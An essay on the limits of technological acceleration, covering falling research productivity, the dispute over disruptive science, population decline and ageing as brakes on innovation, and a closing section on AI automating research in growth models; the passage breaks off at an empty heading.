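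The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip grows by about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Kurzweil's best evidence for exponential progress was the falling cost of computing. His smooth curve is compatible with the complexity brake, because companies kept the curve smooth by hiring more researchers.

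Corn yields rose by an average of 1% to 2% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research to improve corn seed rose about 23-fold. Research productivity fell by about 10% a year counting only seed research, or by about 6% a year counting research on pesticides and other crop protection as well.

In medicine, research effort on new drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per researcher fell by a factor of five. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved by the number of published clinical trials. This ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

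Figures for the whole economy can show total research rising even when the effort per product stays the same, because researchers are spreading out over more and more products. Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem in these case studies by following one product or disease at a time.

Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) used the same method and found falling research productivity among firms in Germany and China.

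The yearly fall in research productivity depends both on how fast technology advances and on how much harder each advance makes the next. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, which measures the second factor, is 3.1 for the US economy but only 0.2 for Moore's law. Each doubling of chip density made further percentage gains only about 15% harder, but research productivity for chips still fell quickly each year because chips improved so quickly. A doubling of technology in the whole economy would make further percentage gains more than eight times harder. A feedback loop confined to chips would therefore need very little extra research effort to outweigh β, at least until transistors ran into physical limits, while a loop across the whole economy would need far more.

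### More to learn before the first discovery

Ideas might get harder to find partly because researchers have to learn more before they can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) called this the burden of knowledge. A new inventor can study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Specialists then need to work in teams, because none of them knows enough to finish the work alone.

Jones found all these changes in US patents from the last quarter of the 20th century. The age at which inventors first patented rose by about 0.6 to 0.7 years per decade, and the average team grew by about 17% per decade. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields. As his theory predicts, teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields with more existing knowledge to absorb. In a later study of Nobel laureates and famous inventors, he found that they began producing major ideas about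 eight years later at the end of the 20th century than at its start, and did not make up for the delay by producing more in middle age.

Longer training explains only a small part of the 41-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. If a career ends at 65, starting at 33 instead of 25 shortens it from 40 years to 32, a loss of 20%. Specialisation and teamwork would have to reduce productivity by much more than this, or other causes must matter more. Better teaching can reduce the burden of learning, as it did with calculus.

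### The dispute over disruptive science

If researchers know more and more about less and less, they may make fewer discoveries that change a whole field. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tested this with 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used an index based on whether later authors still cite the work that came before a discovery. A paper is disruptive if later papers cite it but ignore its references, because it seems to have made them unnecessary. The score is

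(F − B)/(F + B + R)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *B* the number that cite both it and its references, and *R* the number that cite only its references. Scores run from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by almost 100% in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the number of less disruptive works grew, which lowered the average. They suggested that scientists and inventors were drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

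Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that gaps in the databases caused the decline. Suppose three later papers cite only the original paper, five cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references. The score is (3 − 5)/10, or −0.2. If the database has lost the list of references, all eight papers that cite the original seem to cite it alone, and the score rises to 1. Such gaps are more common in older records, so they make older papers look more disruptive. A plotting error hid these scores of 1 in the published charts, but the averages still included them.

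Holst and colleagues checked a sample of the original documents and found that most did have references. They attributed the reported decline to the shrinking share of these faulty entries and found that even random citations would reproduce it. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2024) found a similar problem in the patent data, which omitted citations to patents granted before 1976. Once they corrected for this, the decline was much smaller.

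Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still falls when the faulty entries are left out. They said that their critics' proposed statistical model also shows a highly significant decline, and that the critics' database has nearly three times as many papers without references as the original one. But with millions of papers, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. The reply supports some decline, though not the original figures of 92% and 100%. A fall in this index is also much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the rising research effort needed to improve chips and crops.

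### Harder ideas, or something else?

The strongest recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked patents to 1977–2021 US Census records of private firms with employees. In these data too, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose, as did breakthrough patents and patents cited by inventors at other firms.

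A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. Growth from other sources slowed, especially after 2002, possibly because of changes in regulation or competition. Firms might also be learning less from one another's inventions, which would make ideas part of the problem.

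Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas and that their estimates don't prove cause and effect. The rise in patents per dollar may partly reflect changes in patent law, such as wider protection for software. Their growth data are partial evidence against this explanation, because worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and sales.

One set of results concerns the number of ideas and the other concerns percentage growth, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 100 researchers together find 20 ideas a year in a world that already has 1,000, so the stock grows by 2% a year. When the stock reaches 10,000, the same growth rate takes 200 new ideas a year and therefore 1,000 researchers, even though each finds as many ideas as before. If doubling the number of ideas raises productivity by about a quarter, this example gives a β of 3, almost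 exactly the estimate for the US economy.

Steady percentage growth is the right benchmark for judging whether a singularity is possible, because that depends on percentage growth. There is no obvious reason to use it for judging how well researchers work, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why it should be the benchmark at all.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Early inventors often worked outside any laboratory or research budget, so some of the recorded increase since the 1930s may come from better records. Additional researchers may also be less productive than existing ones. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that average research productivity falls temporarily while people of differing ability move from production into research. But the difference would have to be huge to explain the US figures. If λ were only 0.5, so that four times as many researchers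 produced twice the growth, the 23-fold increase in effort would be equivalent to a less than fivefold increase, and research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of more than eight.

Institutions may also be at fault. US academics with federal grants said in surveys that they spent 42% of their research time on administration in 2005 and 44% in 2018. That is a large share, but it hardly changed, so it can't explain much of the decline in research productivity in those years.

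Drug research is a better test because regulation and difficulty both increased. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They blamed regulators who became more cautious after each scandal, and companies that spent too freely or relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules. They also noted that a new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which remain available and become cheap when their patents expire. Relaxing the rules would not change that, so better institutions would raise growth for a time without stopping the rise in difficulty.

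Finding ideas might become easier again as new fields open. Economists who study only old technologies, such as corn and transistors, may miss fields where ideas are still easy to find. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% between the 1970s and the 2010s, as firms in information and professional services took over. This shift resembles Kurzweil's claim that new methods replace exhausted ones.

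But figures for the whole economy include the new fields. Antibiotics, nuclear power, computers, genetic engineering and the internet all appeared or spread after 1930, and research productivity still fell 41-fold. New fields have helped to keep growth going, but the United States has still needed more and more researchers.

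## Fewer people and fewer inventors

Steady growth has needed more and more researchers, and the population that supplies them will probably start to shrink between the 2050s and the 2080s. If ideas come from people, fewer people will eventually produce fewer new ideas. Population decline can't explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s, because the number of people has more than doubled since then. But it could one day keep technology from advancing beyond some level, which the rising difficulty of finding new ideas does not do on its own.

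### When population will peak

The newest United Nations population projection dates from 2024. Budget cuts have delayed the next one from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The United Nations (2024) expected world population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier.

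More than two-thirds of people already live in countries where women have too few children to replace their generation, according to the Economics Observatory. World population is still growing mainly because the large generations born when families were bigger are now having children.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much earlier, at about 9 billion around 2056. According to the abstract of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), country-specific fertility trends are downward in 219 of 236 countries, and none is levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that recent births in 37 countries were 9.3% below the UN's projections. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy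 demand* (2026), says that population could peak at 8.9 billion by 2053. The UN's low projection of 2022, shown in Capital Group's *How population decline could upend the global economy*, had the same peak and assumed that women would have, on average, half a child fewer than in the main projection.

The UN has a good record of forecasting population. Its 1984 forecast of when the world would reach eight billion people was right to within a few months. But a forecast for the 2080s depends heavily on the choices of women not yet born, and the UN has cut its projection for 2100 by 700 million people in ten years. The recent shortfall in births makes an earlier peak more likely than a later one.

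### How a shrinking population puts a ceiling on progress

Economists usually assumed that population would grow or stay constant. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if it shrinks. In his model everyone has some chance of finding an idea, so the number of people takes the place of research effort in the equation for ideas. Let *g* be today's growth rate of technology and η the rate at which population declines each year. If twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, technology ends up at this multiple of its present level:

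(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, the multiple is e^(g/η).

The total is finite because the amount of future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, all future research equals 200 years of work at today's level, since 1 divided by 0.005 is 200. Suppose that technology now grows by 1% a year. If ideas don't get harder to find, this research multiplies technology by about 7.4. If they get harder to find with a β of 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, it multiplies technology by only about 1.9.

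The table shows the level of technology, starting from 1, for different paths of population.

| Years from now | Population falls 0.5% a year, β = 0 | Population falls 0.5% a year, β = 3 | Population constant, β = 3 | Population grows 0.5% a year, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| 200 | 3.54 | 1.69 | 1.91 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 6.27 | 1.87 | 2.52 | 4.08 |
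| Ceiling | 7.39 | 1.91 | None | None |

With a growing population, technology's growth rate settles at the population growth rate divided by β, here about 0.17% a year, and living standards rise without end. Jones calls this the Expanding Cosmos. With a constant population, progress is also unlimited but gets slower and slower. Living standards stagnate only if the population keeps shrinking towards zero, an outcome he calls the Empty Planet.

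Whether the population shrinks or stays constant makes little difference to technology over the first century. With β at 3, technology after 100 years is 1.50 times today's level if the population shrinks and 1.59 times if it stays constant. Most of the slowdown over that period comes from ideas getting harder to find.

If women had about 1.8 children each, against the 2.1 needed to replace a generation, and generations were 30 years apart, population would shrink by about 0.5% a year in the long run. At 1.3 children, the rate in Italy and Spain in Jones's data, it would shrink by about 1.6% a year. Technology would then multiply by less than 1.9 even if ideas got no harder to find, and by 1.4 if β were 3. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think such a drop in fertility takes little change in behavior, because people have children in whole numbers and only some of them need to stop one child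 earlier.

Jones argues that people in a shrinking population would not grow rich just because each had a larger share of the existing machines and land. Machines and other capital wear out, losing perhaps 3% to 5% of their value each year. That is much faster than population is likely to shrink, so people would have to keep replacing capital, and the amount per person would level off. Land lasts, but one person alone on Earth would not have an enormous income just because she owned all of it.

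Jones also considers a government that tries to maximise everyone's welfare. Parents don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A subsidy for children could correct this and lead to the Expanding Cosmos. But if the government waits too long, even the best policy ends in the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that another child's ideas add too little to justify raising more children.

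In Jones's main example, the opportunity disappears when technological growth falls to 0.1% a year. With the figures in the table and β at 3, that would take about 165 years, by which time population would have fallen to 44% of its starting level. The date depends on how much people value having children and how important ideas are to income, neither of which anyone can measure precisely. Jones says his results are not a forecast. His model could be too optimistic, because it assumes that knowledge is never lost. The Tasmanians, for example, lost the ability to make bone tools. If people lost knowledge at a steady rate, living standards would fall instead of levelling off.

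### Hanson's long pause

Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the economy in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that people try the easiest and most profitable innovations first, which slows growth, but that a richer world with better technology can try more innovations, and that these two effects roughly balance. If the world economy shrank to 60% of its peak, it would therefore produce innovations at no more than 60% of the peak rate.

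Hanson concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt" and would restart only if the economy grew back to its old size. A reader objected that fewer people would innovate more slowly but would not stop. Hanson later added that in a shrinking economy, each year's activity is a smaller fraction of all activity so far, so each year adds a smaller percentage to the stock of innovations. This means the growth rate approaches zero, but the reader is right that it doesn't reach zero on any particular date.

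The pause is therefore better understood as a long period of slow innovation. If an economy shrank by 0.5% a year for a century and then grew at the same rate, it would need another century to regain its old size, with innovation speeding up throughout that second century. Innovation might take even longer to return to its old rate if people had lost the habit of innovating, as Hanson fears.

His argument also applies only once the economy shrinks, which can begin well after population starts to fall. In the table, technology at first improves faster than population falls, so total output keeps rising for about 27 years with β at 3 and about 139 years with β at 0.

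Hanson adds a cost that Jones leaves out. Companies often spend heavily on a factory or a computer system so that each additional product is cheap to make. This pays off only if they have enough customers to share the initial cost. With fewer customers every year, they would return to methods that are cheaper to set up but more expensive to run, and would patch old systems instead of replacing them. Tainter's upkeep costs would then fall on fewer people. Hanson lists more inherited capital per person, less congestion and less environmental damage as benefits, but he does not estimate how these compare with the losses.

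### Why Modis's matching curves prove little

Modis cites Hanson to support a link between population and his complexity curve. Yearly additions to world population peak in 1997 on the S-curve he fitted. His complexity curve has a similar bell shape and follows 23 to 25 years later, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and begin contributing to society.

Any two bell curves will look alike if one is shifted so that their peaks line up. Each curve has only one peak, so the match gives a single lag, with no second case to check it against. The falling side of Modis's complexity curve is also only an extrapolation.

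The lag also depends on the measure of population growth. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, which would make the lag more than fifty years. Modis's explanation concerns newborns, so births would be the natural measure. [Re]Group puts the peak in births in 2012, at 146 million, and adding 23 to 25 years gives a peak in complexity between 2035 and 2037. In the models of Kremer and Jones, ideas depend on the number of people alive, which is still rising.

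Modis also changes Hanson's claim when he restates it. Hanson argued that a shrinking economy innovates less. Modis infers that complexity falls when population *growth* declines, but a population that grows more slowly still has more potential inventors every year. Slower population growth does reduce the growth rate of technology when ideas get harder to find, so the two curves could have a common cause, but their shapes don't show that they do.

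### Could fertility recover?

Jones's ceiling requires population to keep shrinking for centuries, and fertility could recover long before then. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no economic force that would push it back to 2.1 children per woman, and Jones points out that two is not a special number for a family. Singapore's government pays generous incentives to marry and have children, yet Aris reports that fertility there fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. South Korea's rate has risen for two years, but only to about 0.8.

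Groups that have many children could reverse the decline in population even if nobody else had more. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Suppose such groups make up 1% of the world and grow by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.5%. World population would stop falling after about 130 years, at roughly two-thirds of its starting size. This requires the children to stay in the group and raise equally large families, and high fertility has rarely survived rising incomes and longer schooling. Still, 130 years is short compared with the time before Jones's ceiling becomes binding, so a permanent decline is far from certain. Jones also mentions that people might stop dying of old age, which could let population grow despite low fertility.

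### Do more people always invent more?

The Industrial Revolution began in Europe rather than in the more densely populated East, which is hard to explain if population alone drives invention. *Demographic Transformations in the Light of Technological Development*, by Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, cites an estimate that medieval European land could support only a fifth as many people as land in the East. Europeans had to work more land to feed each person, so they had more reason to use machines. Grinin and colleagues think this was one of the reasons the Industrial Revolution began in Europe.

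This is good evidence that the largest population doesn't always invent the most. It is weaker evidence against Kremer's loop, which treats the Old World as one population because its peoples learned from one another. For example, Europe printed its books on paper, a Chinese invention. Still, the example shows that inventions per person can vary a great deal with circumstances, and a shortage of workers may even encourage some kinds of invention.

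The demographer Wolfgang Lutz argues that societies can thrive with fewer births if they invest in education and productivity. His advice, in a release from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, concerns countries such as South Korea, China and Japan. A single country that follows it can still use ideas from elsewhere, but the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas, and Jones expects higher productivity to become harder to achieve. Better education helps if it turns more people into inventors.

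### How long could more researchers postpone the effect?

Only a small part of the world's population does research, and many talented people never get the chance. In another paper, whose abstract appears in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones asks how many researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. The same question will apply increasingly to Africa. According to Think Global Health, sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's births will rise from nearly 30% to 54% by 2100. The number of people able to do research could start falling before world population does if the region's schools and universities remain poor, or keep rising long after world population starts to fall if they improve.

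A larger share of people in research can offset a smaller population, but only until the share stops rising. The table illustrates this, counting from the year population begins to fall by 0.5% a year. It again assumes that technology is growing by 1% a year and that β is 3.

| Rise in the share of people doing research | Years for which it keeps research effort constant | Years for which it keeps technology growing by 1% |
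|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 139 | 20 |
| Rises tenfold | 461 | 66 |

The times in the second column are much longer because keeping research effort constant only requires offsetting the population decline. To keep growth at 1%, research effort must rise by 3% a year, so the share of people doing research has to rise by about 3.5% a year.

A tenfold rise is conceivable. Research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the population has grown about two and a half times, so effort per person has risen roughly ninefold. Some of that increase may come from better records, and a country that has already raised its effort this much can't easily do it again. Poorer countries have more room to raise theirs, and Jones adds that migration to cities, where people may invent more, could also delay stagnation.

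Jones estimates that 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s came from changes that must end, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. Raising the share of people in research could therefore delay the Empty Planet for centuries, but would probably keep growth at its present rate for only a few decades.

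## An ageing population as a spur and then a brake

Low birth rates make a population older well before they make it smaller. In *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2020) forecast that the rising share of older people in the world's population will first speed up technological change and then slow it. They expect a burst of innovation, led by medicine, to begin in the 2030s and a slowdown to begin at the end of this century. The forecast combines a theory of historical cycles with claims about how older people work, spend and invent.

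### Four cycles of six phases

An expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022), divides the last 40,000 years into four "production principles", meaning the main ways people have produced what they need. Hunting and gathering came first, then farming and crafts, then trade and industry, and since 1955 a "scientific-cybernetic" system built on information technology.

Each production principle goes through six phases. New technology appears in a few places, spreads, and reaches an advanced form. It then expands into most regions, dominates the world, and gives way to inventions that don't fit the old system. In the industrial cycle, ocean navigation and water-powered machinery developed in the first phase, the Dutch mechanised their ports in the second, and the British built steam engines in the third. Railways came in the fourth, electricity and cars spread in the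 fifth, and the first computers appeared in the sixth.

The table gives the length of each phase in years. Everything after phase 1 of the last cycle is a forecast.

| Production principle | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer, 38,000–8000 BC | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Craft-agrarian, 8000 BC–1430 | 2,700 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 630 |
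| Trade-industrial, 1430–1955 | 170 | 130 | 100 | 60 | 39 | 26 |
| Scientific-cybernetic, 1955–2090 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Average share of the first three cycles | 31% | 25% | 17% | 12% | 9% | 6% |

Each phase takes up a similar share of every cycle, and Grinin and colleagues use this to forecast the current one. If its first phase of 40 years is 31% of the total, the cycle should last about 127 years, and the remaining phases about 32, 22, 15, 11 and 7 years. They chose slightly different round figures. To show how stable the shares are, they report averages that include the current cycle, although most of that cycle is forecast from those same shares. They also had some freedom in placing the boundaries. For example, they date the start of farming to 10,000 years ago, within a range of 9,000 to 12,000.

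They claim that change speeds up and slows down within each cycle, with bursts of innovation in phases 1 and 3 and slower progress in phases 2 and 6. Their measure, the milestone rate, doesn't show this pattern. The rate is 1 divided by the length of a phase, and because phases usually get shorter, it rises throughout every cycle except for two falls in 40,000 years. Both falls come in phase 1, when they expect a burst of innovation. After 1955 the rate dropped by about a third.

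### Why the date moved from 2018 to 2106

To date a singularity, the authors treat the start of each phase as a milestone and fit a hyperbola to these dates, as Korotayev had done with the lists of Modis and Panov. The 19 phases completed by 1995 give a singularity in 2018. Adding the phase that began in 1995 and three that have not started moves it to 2106. R² is 0.98 in both cases.

The 2018 curve has already proved wrong. On that curve, the phase that began in 1995 lasted only about 11 years, but the authors now expect it to last until 2030. They regard the slowdown since the 1970s as a pause before the next acceleration and treat 2106 as their main result.

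The later date comes almost entirely from the forecasts. The four added phases, taken alone, lie very close to the curve

y = 3/(2100 − t)

In 2055, for example, this gives 3/45, or one phase per 15 years, which is the length they forecast. The lengths they chose therefore already implied a singularity around 2100, and the close fit of the combined curve does not test whether those lengths are right.

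Any cycle with these proportions leads to a singularity soon after its end. The six hunter-gatherer phases fit the same formula to within about 11% if the singularity is placed at about 5000 BC. Technological change continued after that date because people had taken up farming and a new cycle was under way. If a fifth production principle began in 2090, the same procedure would move the date of the singularity again. The theory of cycles gives no reason for the cycles to stop, so the case for a lasting slowdown depends on ageing.

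Grinin and colleagues find that their milestone rate followed world population closely until the 1990s, with a correlation of 0.93. But they forecast a new acceleration, with the rate rising two and a half times between 2030 and 2070, a period in which the UN expects population to grow by only about a fifth. Something other than the number of people would have to drive that acceleration.

### How ageing would speed change up and then slow it

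In the first stage, growing numbers of old people want treatments that keep them healthy, and governments want them to work longer. Pension funds and health budgets supply the capital, while employers who can't find enough workers turn to machines. Better medicine lengthens lives, which further increases demand for it. The authors expect medicine to combine with biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics, 3D printing and computing into self-regulating systems, such as robots that care for the elderly.

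They expect the disadvantages to dominate after about the 2070s. Older people learn new skills more slowly, buy fewer new things and have less reason to pursue a career. With fewer children, families also spend less on preparing the next generation. The authors concede that older people may welcome novelty in medicine, but doubt that this extends to other products.

They also expect people to stop wanting to consume more every year, an aim they call "rather absurd". Economic growth would then matter less than quality and long life, and society might settle into slower, more comfortable development. Invention would not necessarily decline. A medicine that adds ten healthy years could matter more to an older society than making more cars, even if GDP barely rose.

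The paper doesn't calculate when the brake should become stronger than the spur. Its only demographic reason for the timing is that Africa and South Asia will also have aged by the end of the century, leaving no young regions. But demand for medicine and the shortage of workers won't disappear in the 2070s, and if the theory is right, older consumers in Europe and Japan are already cautious. Both the spur and the brake should therefore be visible today in the countries that aged first.

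### Robots where younger workers are scarce

The best evidence that ageing spurs technological change comes from industrial robots. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) studied the growth in robots across 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. Where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, firms added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. The average increase was 3 per thousand. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot growth.

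Cause and effect could run the other way, because young people move to places with good jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, long before firms there bought many robots, and found a similar effect. Ageing before 1990 did not predict later robot use, which makes sense if firms respond to present and expected shortages of workers. Within the United States, companies that install robots were also more likely to operate in faster-ageing areas.

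This is strong evidence that a shortage of younger workers encourages automation, but it concerns factories. Firms bought robots because they lacked people for manual production work, and the two economists found no similar effect outside industry. Grinin and colleagues expect the largest gains in services, including care and education, where there is not yet evidence of this effect.

Patent data can be used to test whether ageing affects the invention of robots as well as their use. A rise of 20 percentage points in the ageing ratio, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, increased robot patents by 24% relative to other patents. Ageing countries did not shift towards patents on computers, nanotechnology or medicines, and in some of these fields the link with ageing was negative. The result therefore shows that ageing changes what people invent, but not that they invent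 more in total.

The lack of a link between ageing and innovation in medicines is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because drug companies sell worldwide and an ageing Japan can encourage research in Switzerland. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite two studies of particular types of medicine, and both found more innovation where demographic change had enlarged the market. Demand from older patients will probably push research towards their diseases. But drug research now yields so few new medicines per dollar that a large increase in spending may produce only a small increase in treatments.

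The claim about pension capital has the least support. Many countries, including Germany and France, pay most pensions from current taxes and contributions and have no large fund to invest. Ageing makes those pensions more expensive and leaves governments with less money for research.

### What happened in Japan

Japan has aged further than any other large country. Grinin and colleagues blame its weak growth and long deflation on older people who prefer saving to spending. But Japanese households save a much smaller share of their income than they did in 1990, when the population was far younger. The fall in the number of working-age adults also explains much of the weak growth. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) found that output per working-age adult rose by 31.9% in Japan between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5% in the United States.

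Japanese companies also kept inventing. Japan and Germany together produced more than 80% of the robots that firms worldwide installed in 2017. Japan is therefore poor evidence that older societies lose interest in new technology, although ageing didn't make its economy accelerate either.

American states provide better evidence that ageing can act as a brake. Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) studied the ageing that was predictable from each state's earlier population, which excludes the effect of later migration. Between 1980 and 2010, a 10% increase in the share of people aged 60 or over reduced output per person by 5.5%. Two-thirds of that reduction came from slower growth in output per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier compared countries and found no negative link between ageing and economic growth, which they suggested automation might explain. American factories used fewer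 robots than those in Germany, Japan or South Korea, so automation may have offset less of the effect of ageing in the United States. If so, whether ageing slows an economy depends on how much of the missing workers' work machines can do.

### Do older scientists have fewer new ideas?

Ageing may slow invention by making scientists less creative, as well as by making consumers more cautious. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, examined 241 million articles from the last two centuries. They found that in every field and period, scientists drew on older ideas, produced less disruptive work and criticised new work more often as they aged.

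In 2026 the same three researchers and Yiling Lin published a study of 12.5 million scholars who each wrote at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. They distinguished disruption, replacing old ideas with a new one, from novelty, combining existing ideas in a new way. According to The Jerusalem Post, scientists became less likely to produce highly disruptive work as their careers went on, although older scientists could stay productive and influential by extending established lines of research.

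Missing references make older papers look more disruptive than they were. Because a scientist's first papers are her oldest, this could also create a false decline in disruptiveness with age. Comparing young and old scientists who publish in the same year largely avoids the problem, and the decline appears in every period, which suggests that missing references don't explain all of it. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, reports a similar pattern in citations. Papers from early in a career receive more of them, from a wider range of fields.

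Studies that count publications are less discouraging. *Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) describes a study of 11,500 Norwegian scientists whose output peaked late in their careers, and a Spanish study in which the best scientists published as much or more as they got older. It also shows how easily age can be confused with generation. A 60-year-old professor in 1990 had trained and found work under different conditions from a 40-year-old colleague, so a gap in their output may have little to do with ageing. Kyvik and Olsen compared surveys of Norwegian professors from 1982, 1992 and 2001 and concluded that the apparent decline with age might be a difference between generations. The 2026 study avoids this problem by following the same people through their careers, though it can't fully separate the effect of getting older from changes in science over the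 same years.

### Would healthier old people invent more?

Poor health is unlikely to be the main reason that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018) cites evidence that the mental abilities researchers need decline substantially only from about age 80, after most have retired, but disruptive work becomes less common much earlier. The medicine that Grinin and colleagues expect may therefore not reverse most of this decline in disruptive work.

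Careers seem to matter more. Cui, Wu and Evans found that early success made scientists turn to older ideas sooner, while changing fields or working with young colleagues delayed this. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans said that famous scholars come under pressure to return to the work that made them famous. Better health would not remove that pressure, but universities could make it easier to change fields.

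Longer healthy careers would also help with the burden of knowledge. Retiring at 73 instead of 65 would make up for the eight-year delay Benjamin Jones found in the start of great inventors' careers. His result suggests that the age at which people are most creative is not biologically fixed.

The same long careers could keep newcomers out. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared the fields of nearly 500 star life scientists who died early with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Liang, Wang and Lazear (2018) found that countries with older populations had fewer entrepreneurs at every age, perhaps because older colleagues held the jobs in which young people learn to run a company.

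American universities have already moved towards longer careers. Until 1994, they could force professors to retire at 70, as Nintil explains. *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly* attributes most of the recent ageing of American scientists to the large baby-boom generation, and some to later retirement after the rule ended. Young scientists have also had to wait longer for independence. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that the average age at which researchers with PhDs received their first major grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. That delay began long before 1994, so later retirement can't be its only cause.

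Even a strong effect of age would slow invention less than the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If scientists under 45 were twice as likely as older ones to make an important discovery, and the share of older scientists rose from 50% to 70%, discoveries per scientist would fall by 13%. Research productivity in the United States has fallen by about that much every three years since the 1930s. The loss from ageing would also stop growing once the share of older scientists levelled off, unless medicine kept extending careers.

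## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

The feedback loop between population and technology broke when richer societies stopped having more children. Scott Alexander argued in a 2019 Slate Star Codex essay that AI could restore it. If wealth could buy machines that do research, more wealth would again mean more researchers, and growth could become hyperbolic again. Factories can build computers much faster than parents can raise inventors, so the number and age of people in the world would matter less.

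Alexander didn't think AI had to be much smarter than people to restart the acceleration, as long as spending more money on it kept producing more research. AI that only assists people may not meet this condition. He told a reader that if one AI system doubles a researcher's progress, giving her a second one won't triple it.

### When machines do all the research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) puts this idea into equations. In one of its examples, AI replaces people in every research task, so progress depends on the number of machines instead of the number of researchers. Technology then reaches infinity at a finite date if β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is below 1.

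The condition follows from the feedback strength, λθ − β. If people still make the goods and machines do only the research, doubling technology doubles output, and a society that invests a constant share of its output can afford twice as many machines, so θ is 1. If λ is also 1, the feedback strength is 1 − β, or about −2 for the US economy, where β is about 3. With these values, growth might jump when machines took over research, but would then slow again.

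The result changes if machines also make all the goods, including more machines. Output then depends on technology multiplied by the number of machines, so the machines multiply at a percentage rate proportional to technology. Combining this with the equation for ideas gives, in the long run,

K ∝ A^(1 + β)

where *K* is the number of machines and *A* the level of technology. With β at 3, technology doubles when there are 16 times as many machines, and the machines then multiply twice as fast as before. Their growth rate keeps rising with their number, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date however large β is. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of the economics of advanced AI. Fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

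### The slowest tenth of the work

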